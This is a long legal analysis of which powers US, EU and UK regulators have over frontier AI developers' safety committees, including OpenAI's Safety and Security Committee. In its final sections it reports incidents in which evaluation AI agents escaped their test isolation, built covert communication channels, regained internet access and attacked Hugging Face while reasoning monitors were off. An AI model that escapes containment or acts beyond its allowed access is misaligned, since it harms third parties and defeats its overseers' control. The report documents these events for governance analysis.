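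The new AI laws make these older powers more useful because they create specific duties that a company might have broken. All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its new model is safe to release, and an employee tells the attorney general that the committee had heard it was not. The committee's minutes and briefing papers would be the obvious evidence of what the company knew, and a company that claimed good faith might want to produce them itself. The attorney general could also question the chair under oath about why the committee accepted the safety case.

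In the running example, a subpoena, like the notice under the invented statute, cannot produce the minutes of a meeting that has not taken place. The attorney general could demand the briefing papers beforehand, but a company that objected could easily prolong the dispute past the meeting. The subject of the investigation must also fall within the office's authority. Wanting to follow an important decision as it happens would be a weak reason for a subpoena if nothing suggested that the company had broken the law.

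### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, has similar powers nationwide. Under section 20 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The demand can require documents, written answers or oral testimony from anyone who may have information relevant to a suspected violation, including an individual director. The FTC must state in the demand what conduct it is investigating and which law may apply. The recipient can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

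Section 6(b) of the same Act allows the FTC to order companies to file special reports or answer specific questions in writing about their business, without suspecting a particular offence. The section lists "management" and "practices" among the subjects it covers. The FTC used this power in September 2025, when it asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. It could also ask frontier developers how their safety committees decide on releases, and request supporting documents. But the company would answer in writing, so a committee's chair would not have to answer an official's questions in person.

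Section 9 of the FTC Act is an older power that looks more like inspection. It gives the FTC's agents access, at all reasonable times, to the documentary evidence of a company under investigation, and a right to copy it. In *FTC v. American Tobacco Co.* (1924), the Supreme Court rejected the agency's claim to a general right to go through tobacco companies' papers. Justice Holmes wrote that Congress would have to use the clearest language to authorise such fishing expeditions. His caution counts against reading section 9 as including a right to attend meetings.

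An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, and Axios reported that the investigation had been under way for weeks. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders may not learn for some time whether it has asked for committee minutes. One possible ground for such a demand is deception. If a developer tells customers that an independent committee reviews the safety of its models, and the committee's papers show that it does not, the FTC could treat the claim as a deceptive practice.

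The FTC might have more difficulty with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee than with a committee of an ordinary company, because the FTC has limited enforcement powers over nonprofits such as the OpenAI Foundation. It might still be able to get the committee's papers, because a civil investigative demand can go to people and organisations that are not suspects, and OpenAI's executives presumably keep copies of what they send to the committee. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also have powers over the foundation under charity law.

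Congressional committees can demand documents and testimony too, though they are not regulators. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers in November, plan to investigate AI companies. A congressional committee could question a safety committee's chair at a public hearing, but, like the FTC, it would be asking about decisions the company had already made or was still making, and it would not be present when the company made them.

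### Voluntary federal arrangements

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security." Its goals include reducing burdensome regulation and working with the private sector to protect information systems (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). The order also set up a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine frontier models before their public release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). A developer that declines does not need the government's approval to release its model. The scheme concerns models, and testing one gives officials no right to hear what the developer's directors think of the results.

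A president can tell federal agencies what to do, but needs legal authority to impose duties on private companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act, to make developers report certain safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI, has more experience testing frontier models than any other federal body. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. The center tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The center has no general power to demand a model, a committee's minutes or an interview, but a developer could agree to give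 its staff such access on terms set by the agreement.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, deals more directly with boards. The companies, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, promised controls to monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee. The committee will oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

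If a company keeps its promise to have a board committee, at least some directors will have seen the auditor's findings, and an investigator will know whose papers to ask for. But the Accord does not require the committee to approve a release, and none of the four commitments involves reporting to the government. Crowell & Moring also note that the Accord does not support making the commitments law immediately and says only that this may make sense "over time".

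Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, is one of its four leaders. The group has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. A presidential announcement does not give it the power to question companies. The FTC has such power, but it comes from the FTC Act and is subject to the Act's procedures.

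### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A company that supplies models to the military might rely on the contract exception if its contract barred it from disclosing something SB 53 requires it to report.

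By the start of December 2026, pressure on the state laws had not removed any of the powers described above. Trump signed an order against state AI regulation in December 2025, barely a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) recounts. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. The federal government can ask a court to strike down a statute, but it must show that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

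Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier AI. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting it to pre-empt only state laws less strict than the federal one. That version would leave states free to grant more access than Congress does. A broader pre-emption clause could override the state reporting duties and remove some of the reasons an attorney general might have to investigate. General laws against fraud would probably survive unless Congress displaced them too.

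State laws in California and New York allow a developer to follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's. Illinois goes further, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but accepts only a federal standard that also matches its requirements on risk assessment and independent audits. A developer therefore could not avoid the Illinois audit requirement by adopting a federal standard that did not require audits.

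### The request under current American law

In the running example, the committee can refuse to let a US state or federal regulator attend next week's meeting. An attorney general or the FTC may be able to obtain the minutes and question the chair later, if the demand relates to a proper investigation. The table shows what a public official can do under each instrument without the company's consent.

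| Instrument | Attend the meeting | Read the minutes | Question the chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | No | No; the state receives summaries and incident reports | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | No | No express right; the office may add reporting duties by rule | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028) | No | No; a private auditor may see them, and officials receive a redacted audit report | No |
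| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | No; they concern private assessors | No | No |
| State attorney-general subpoena | No | Yes, if relevant to an investigation | Yes, under oath |
| FTC civil investigative demand | No | Yes, if relevant to a suspected violation | Yes, under oath |
| FTC section 6(b) order | No | Possibly, as supporting documents | No; the company answers in writing |
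| Executive Order 14409 and the federal testing center | No | No | No |
| White House Accord (29 September 2026) | No | No; audit reports go to the board committee | No |

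## What can regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom demand?

The European Commission can demand much more from a frontier developer than any American office created for AI can. It can require documents from the company, have its own experts test the model and, in serious cases, keep the model off the EU market. But its powers over models do not include entering the company's premises, summoning a director or attending a meeting. The UK has no statute designed for frontier developers, although the communications regulator Ofcom has strong investigative powers over some of the services they run.

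### Powers over models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which requires providers to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health or safety, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Only the European Commission can supervise and enforce this chapter, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, and it does so through its AI Office. An Irish regulator therefore could not enforce these rules against OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of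 EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

To obtain a safety committee's papers, the Commission would most likely use *Article 91* of the AI Act, which lets it request the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies. The Act does not require providers to keep minutes of their safety committees, but minutes could still be necessary evidence, because a company that claims to have weighed a risk properly may have little else to show how it did so. A provider could more easily resist a demand for every paper the committee had seen in the past year.

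The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Article 91 sets no minimum deadline, so the Commission could ask for a committee's briefing papers within days, whereas the invented statute in the running example gave the company fourteen. The company can ask for more time. It answers through its lawyers or the people authorised to represent it. Article 91 does not let the Commission choose who replies, so the Commission can ask the company why the committee accepted a test result but cannot make the chair explain in person.

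Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. It must first consult "the Board", which is a group of member state representatives, not the company's directors. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

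*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, sets out what that access can involve. The Commission may ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company gives its employees. It may also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers were doing. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous twelve months. An organisation that already assesses models for OpenAI could therefore face questions about its independence.

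The regulation refers only to access to a model, so employee-level access does not extend to internal meetings. An official with an engineer's login could examine the model but would not gain any right to hear the engineer's managers discuss it.

The AI Office can invite a company to a "structured dialogue" about its internal testing, safeguards and other procedures before requesting access to a model. The chair of the company's safety committee would be a sensible representative. The company can decline, because refusing a dialogue is not grounds for a fine.

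Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A developer could offer to admit an official to its safety committee's meetings, which is the only way to create an enforceable right to attend under the model rules. It is unclear whether this would work, because an observer watches how a company handles a risk but does not directly reduce the risk. The company would also have to make the offer voluntarily.

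Under the procedural rules, the Commission can also order interim measures in urgent cases if the evidence suggests an infringement. These include keeping a model off the market, so the Commission could block an imminent release without any right to hear the committee discuss it. A company might challenge such an order because the Act's articles on models do not mention interim measures. They authorise the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, and a court could decide that stopping a release goes beyond that. The same objection would apply with more force if the Commission used its procedural rules to give itself a right to attend meetings.

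According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, an existing EU regulation on market surveillance gives model providers procedural rights. The Commission must give exact reasons for a measure, explain how the company can challenge it, and normally allow at least ten working days for a response before deciding. In fining proceedings, the company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing and can ask to see the Commission's file.

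Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq, the Commission can impose them on a company that ignores a request for information, gives incomplete or misleading answers, or obstructs an evaluation. A company that only turned an official away from a committee meeting would have done none of these things.

### The Code of Practice and company boards

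A developer can show that it meets its duties by following the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Signatories must define who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of the company. The Code presumes that a company has done this properly if, among other things, it assigns oversight of risk management to a board committee, such as a risk committee, or to another suitable independent body. Executives manage the risks, and at least one executive who does not run research or another risk-creating activity should monitor that work.

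The board also monitors whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money and computing power. Kodama and Chen list further commitments, including letting employees challenge risk decisions and rewarding risk staff for accurate estimates. The Code therefore encourages developers to create a board committee that general company law does not require, but it gives officials no right to attend the committee's meetings.

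The AI Office receives written accounts instead. Signatories send it their safety framework and, normally by the time a model goes on the EU market, a Model Report. The report must explain why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed. The public may see only a summary, but the Office is entitled to an unredacted version, except where national security law requires redactions. If the Office later obtains the committee's minutes under Article 91, it can compare them with the report.

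Signatories must also report serious incidents within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must submit a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. Meta declined to sign the Code. The Commission's guidelines, quoted by Kodama and Chen, say that companies that don't sign may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

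### The first binding requests

The Commission sent its first requests under the Act in late August 2026. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. According to Mondaq, the Commission used one set of requests to ask developers of advanced models about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. In another set, it asked companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data to supply those summaries and explain how they complied with copyright rules. Neither account mentions questions about boards or safety committees.

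In early November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had filed incident reports, but her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her view that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

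In December, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had sent only information requests and was assessing the answers, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Some news reports called these inquiries an investigation. Citing Bloomberg, the Newsit article said that formal proceedings might begin that month or in January. The AI Office has limited staff for such work. Before its full powers took effect, only 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*.

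### Stronger powers in neighbouring laws

The EU had already given the Commission wider investigative powers over large technology companies. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online services deal with illegal content and other risks. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how "gatekeepers", a small group of companies that includes Google, Meta and Microsoft, treat their competitors and customers.

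Under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), European Commission officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records, seal rooms, and require explanations of its algorithms and business practices. They can also question staff during these inspections (Article 69 of the DSA and Article 23 of the DMA). Outside inspections, they can interview only people who consent (Articles 68 and 22). The Commission can also monitor compliance, for example by ordering a company to keep documents or by appointing external auditors (Articles 72 and 26).

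In 2026 the EU gave the AI Office similar inspection powers through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. These powers apply to AI systems, meaning products built around a model, but not to the models themselves. *Article 75* puts the AI Office in charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude as consumer products. *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, published on ai-act-law.eu, lets inspectors enter premises in the EU, examine books and data, and ask staff for oral explanations. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary.

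Some member states criticised even this power. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that an early draft obliged the AI Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. A later draft made this optional, as the final text does.

| Power | AI Act: models | AI Act: a developer's own AI systems | DSA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
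| Demand documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enter premises | No | Yes, within the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Question staff during an inspection | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interview a director at another time | No | No express power | Only with consent | Only with consent |
| Attend a board or committee meeting | No | No | No | No |

The contrast is strong evidence that the Commission has no right of entry under the rules for models. Parliament and the Council could have reused wording from the DSA and the DMA, which they passed in 2022, two years before the AI Act. When they amended the Act in 2026, they added powers of entry and questioning for AI systems but not to the articles on models.

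A court would probably treat the AI Act's lack of interview and inspection powers as deliberate and leave it to the legislature to add them. The Commission's best counter-argument is Article 89, which lets the AI Office take "the necessary actions" to monitor providers of models. Similarly broad wording helped the American fisheries agency in *Relentless*. But the DSA uses almost the same phrase in its article on monitoring and still has separate articles on interviews and inspections, which would have been largely unnecessary if monitoring already included them. The legislature may also have left these powers out of the AI Act because much of the evidence about a dangerous model is in the model itself, to which the Act gives the Commission unusually deep access.

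The Commission might try to obtain documents about a model by inspecting the product built on it. That inspection would have to concern the rules for AI systems, such as the ban on certain manipulative uses, whereas a model's ability to attack computer networks falls mainly under the rules for models. Using a product inspection as a pretext to investigate the model would be risky. In 2015 the Court of Justice annulled two competition inspections of the German railway company Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had briefed its officials beforehand about a suspicion outside the stated subject of the first inspection. If inspectors found the committee's minutes during a genuine inspection, the Commission would have a better case for using them, since Article 75a lets it use what it collects for the purposes of the whole AI Act.

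The DSA and the DMA also apply to only some developers. Google, Meta and xAI belong to groups that run designated platforms, so the Commission could inspect them under the DSA if it suspected that an AI feature on a platform was spreading illegal content. Under the DSA's rules for very large services, the Commission can inspect OpenAI only in connection with a service it has designated.

### The request in the European Union

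The model in the running example is not yet on sale, so the company may argue that the AI Act does not apply. The Act exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing whether the Act covered the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market. The article predicts that this reading will lead to legal disputes.

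The committee's model has not escaped, so that statement favours the company. But the guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote allow for information requests "throughout the entire model lifecycle". A company that already sells other models in the EU must have working procedures for managing systemic risk. The Commission could ask how the safety committee applies those procedures, even if the Act does not yet cover the new model.

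If the request is valid, the Commission can demand the briefing papers before the committee's meeting and the minutes once they exist. It can send the company written questions about the chair's reasoning and invite the chair to a structured dialogue, but the chair can decline. The committee can also refuse to admit a Commission official to the meeting. If the Commission had evidence of an infringement and thought the release dangerous, it could try to delay the release with an interim order. The company could challenge that order, but the Commission would have a written rule to rely on, which it would lack if it insisted on attending the meeting.

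### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models, often before their release. No statute created it or gave it powers over companies, so it relies on agreements with developers. Like a minister, its staff could probably attend a safety committee meeting at the company's invitation without a new law. They could present their test results and hear how the members responded. If the company refused, the institute could neither order it to cooperate nor fine it.

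Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Later that year Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. By autumn 2026 the government had not introduced it. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had proposed a separate bill that would have created an AI authority and made companies let accredited auditors examine their systems and processes, but it did not become law.

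### Ofcom and the Online Safety Act

Ofcom has different powers under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. It can demand any information it needs for its work under the Act, and can make a company demonstrate its systems while officials watch remotely. During an investigation, it can require a company's current and former officers and employees to attend an interview and answer questions. The Commission has no equivalent power over the directors of a model's provider. Ofcom can also audit a company and enter its business premises after giving notice or with a warrant.

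Another power lets Ofcom appoint a "skilled person", usually an outside specialist rather than an official, to report on a company's compliance or on the risk that it will fail to comply. The company pays for this, and it and its staff must give all the assistance the specialist reasonably requires. A specialist reviewing how the board handled illegal content could use this duty to ask for minutes, and might argue that it extends to sitting in on a meeting. The Act does not mention meetings, so the company could reply that papers and interviews are enough. This power is still the closest that British online safety law comes to making a company admit someone to its board meetings.

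These powers cover only some AI services. The Act applies to search services, services where users can encounter content from other users, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that this includes platforms where people create and share chatbots, and AI tools that search several websites. Private conversations with a chatbot that neither searches several websites nor lets users share content with each other fell outside the Act. The government said in February 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Even then, the Act would regulate services people use, not a developer's decision to train or release a model.

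Its subject matter is also narrow. Ofcom's codes recommend that a large service's most senior governing body review each year how the service manages illegal-content risks, and Ofcom can demand the papers for that review. Ofcom would find it harder to obtain a paper on whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, unless the paper also dealt with what users might encounter on a regulated service.

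In the running example, neither the AI Security Institute nor Ofcom can insist on attending next week's meeting. The institute can ask for everything the regulator wants, but the company can refuse. Ofcom could demand the minutes if the new model were going to power a search service and the committee had discussed tests in which the model gave children instructions for self-harm. Ofcom could also compel the chair to attend an interview, but only after opening an investigation into a suspected breach. If the committee had discussed only the model's ability to break into computer networks, Ofcom would probably have no basis for either demand.

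## How did two attorneys general gain a channel into OpenAI's governance, and how far does it reach?

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their powers over charities to obtain regular meetings with the people who run OpenAI and advance notice of certain changes to its structure. No AI statute gives a regulator such meetings and notice. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and reorganising its business over the objection of either official would have been risky. But the arrangement gives them no place at meetings of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and in 2026 both resorted to subpoenas.

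### Why charity law applied to OpenAI

A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors misuse its assets. Its beneficiaries are usually too numerous and scattered to oversee it, so American states give that task to the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), because the nonprofit's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. AGI is roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

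A California statute beginning at section 12580 of the Government Code gives the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, the main responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, protecting charitable assets and making sure that charities follow their articles of incorporation. The statute also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, so it applies to OpenAI even though OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware. Under section 12588, Bonta can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes, order people to answer questions under oath and demand documents.

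These powers mattered because the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial business, and in 2024 the company proposed to end that control. A charity that gives up a valuable business must receive a fair return and remain able to pursue its mission. An attorney general who thinks a deal will fail either requirement can ask a court to intervene. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reported that Bonta and Jennings could complicate or halt the plan.

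Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and later hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis. After she and Bonta pressed the company, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In September 2025, during the review, the two officials wrote to OpenAI to ask for more information about its safety precautions, after lawsuits and press reports had linked ChatGPT to several deaths. Product safety was relevant to a review under charity law because the nonprofit's purpose is to make AI beneficial.

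An ordinary company can reorganise without satisfying an attorney general that a charity has been treated fairly. If a public benefit corporation disregards its public purpose, only its shareholders can sue to enforce that purpose, as the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out. The statement comes from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and former OpenAI staff who opposed the original plan. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it never had a charity's business to convert, so neither attorney general had a similar decision to make about it. They could investigate it for fraud, as they could any company.

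Even at OpenAI, charity law applies to the business only through the nonprofit. If the nonprofit had given up control, the attorneys general could still have supervised its grants and investments, but as charity regulators they would have had almost no say over how the company built its models. By insisting that the nonprofit keep control, they also preserved most of their own authority over OpenAI.

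### What the committee can do under the California memorandum

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding*, dated 27 October 2025, contains the terms. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, and OpenAI made commitments about how it would govern itself. His agreement depended on the accuracy of the information OpenAI had given him, and he reserved all his other rights.

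The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special shares in OpenAI Group PBC that give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the development of models as well as their release.

Paragraph 9 requires a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The SSC is therefore more powerful than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests, because the framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive. These powers also make the SSC more like the committee in the running example.

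Outsiders cannot tell, however, whether the SSC has to approve every major release or whether a release goes ahead unless the SSC steps in. This is because the memorandum refers to a September 2024 board resolution for the SSC's powers, and OpenAI has published neither that resolution nor the contract.

Paragraph 10 makes the SSC's chair, rather than a public official, an observer of the company's board. The chair must be a director of the foundation and may not be a director of the company. The chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything regularly shared with the company's directors, plus any additional safety and security information they get. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, has chaired the SSC since before the restructuring. He owes his duties to the foundation, its mission and the public it serves, and the memorandum does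 not require him to tell the attorney general what he hears.

This is a sensible way to inform the SSC. If the company's directors discuss a rival's launch date or a delay to a safety test, Kolter can hear it first-hand and raise it with his committee. The attorney general learns of it only if somebody at OpenAI tells him or he demands the relevant documents.

### What the attorney general receives

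Paragraph 18 requires members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior members of the company to be available quarterly "and more frequently as needed". OpenAI must help set the agenda beforehand and provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. These meetings let Bonta's staff receive reports and question people, but not watch decisions being made.

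The memorandum gives the attorney general no seat on the SSC, no right to observe its meetings and no right to its minutes. Bonta could argue that "timely information" about operations includes the reasons for a major release. OpenAI could reply that a written summary is enough. If Bonta claimed that the two sides had understood the minutes to be included, OpenAI could also cite paragraph 25, under which the memorandum contains all the agreed terms.

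Paragraph 19 requires the foundation to give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four kinds of change:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- an amendment that takes away the foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its special shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

A notice counts as filed only if it includes all the material facts. Under paragraph 20, Bonta can hire experts to review the transaction and have the foundation pay the reasonable cost. None of this applies to the release of a model, even a dangerous one. The foundation has to give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but not of decisions the SSC makes under that authority.

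OpenAI cannot withdraw from the memorandum on its own, because both sides must agree in writing to end it. The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes, but the memorandum sets no fines for a breach. It is between the attorney general and the nonprofit foundation, so the company is not a party. If the company refused to send an executive to a quarterly meeting, Bonta would probably have to ask the court to make the foundation use its control over the company.

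Delaware's terms are nearly the same. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October 2025, after securing similar commitments on the SSC's powers and its chair's right to observe. Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two documents also finds matching provisions on meetings, notices and experts. The differences are mainly about California's local interests, such as keeping OpenAI's headquarters in the state. Delaware's attorney general has no seat on the SSC either.

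If Bonta made the running example's request to OpenAI, he could ask for an extra meeting with senior executives before the SSC decided, and question them about the model's test results. The memorandum does not specify who judges whether such a meeting is needed. Kolter would not have to attend unless he also belonged to the Mission and Strategy Committee. To obtain the minutes, Bonta would do better to use section 12588, because the minutes could show whether the foundation was putting its mission first, but that power would not let him attend the SSC's meeting.

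### The committee's record

Kolter testified about how the SSC had used its powers in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. In its September 2026 assessment, Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that the SSC's questions or requests for data had delayed a model before its final review on many other occasions, and that there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

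This is good evidence that the SSC does more than receive briefings. But in the quoted testimony, Kolter does not say which models it delayed, why, or whether the delays came after the memorandum. They may have come earlier, since the SSC already had oversight powers in 2024. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked them to give up much.

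The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 was a harder test. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on unreleased models, using many AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. By mid-May they were communicating through an improvised message board, and a team at OpenAI noticed this but did not understand why it mattered.

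On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and resumed the evaluations three days later. The agents then found another way to communicate and regained access to the internet.

Over a weekend in July, about 700 of some 1,200 agents attacked Hugging Face. They ran code on its production servers, stole internal credentials and copied private software. OpenAI realised its models were responsible only about a week later, after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

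Little is publicly known about the SSC's role. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation, but not whether anyone told it about the earlier escapes or whether it had reviewed the decision to resume testing on 7 July. The SSC's power to stop a release would not have helped, because the models were unreleased. Its broader authority also covers development, so it could probably have required stronger isolation or monitoring if it knew there was a problem.

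A public official at the SSC's meetings in May or June might not have learned anything useful either. If the engineers had not recognised the message board as a warning, they would have had little reason to raise it with the committee. By early July, after a server crash and a decision to restart, a well-informed committee would have had much more to discuss. An official who saw its papers could at least have found out whether the committee had been told.

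### The critics' assessment

Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with the agreements in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant with the commitment that the SSC can halt releases, based largely on Kolter's testimony. It could only presume compliance on the meetings with the attorneys general, because nothing about their frequency or content was public. It found OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission when they decide on safety, and with the promise to give the nonprofit adequate resources.

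The criticism about resources is the stronger of the two. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of any staff assigned to help them oversee the company. The foundation's first full-time hires, announced in March 2026, worked on grants and general operations. A part-time committee without staff depends largely on the executives it supervises to tell it what is wrong. OpenAI may provide support that it has not announced.

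The campaign's evidence on the directors' motives is weaker. The Hugging Face incident shows serious failures in testing and monitoring, but not that anyone put profit first. Staff might have resumed the evaluations to save time before a launch, or because they believed they had fixed the fault and wanted to learn how dangerous the models were. The SSC's records might help show which explanation is right, if the question reached the committee.

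In 2025, Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require the SSC to document important decisions, such as releases, as it made them. Under charity law, the attorneys general can act if the SSC lets a dangerous model go ahead for commercial reasons, but they need evidence that those were its reasons. The foundation also has a financial interest, because it held about 26 per cent of the company after the restructuring and will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A record made at the time would help show whether such interests had influenced a decision.

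Two other commitments fell due in late October 2026. The company had to publish its first annual report on its progress towards the mission, and the foundation had to have a second director, besides Kolter, who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI had done neither by early September. At that time, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, including two whom OpenAI had appointed in July. The foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who appears to meet the requirement for a second director. It is unclear whether the company has published the report.

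### From meetings to subpoenas

After the Hugging Face attack, the attorneys general used subpoenas rather than rely on their regular meetings. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September 2026. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had also served a subpoena.

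Both officials could investigate without the restructuring agreements. Alabama's attorney general had already begun an inquiry in August under the state's consumer protection laws, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026).

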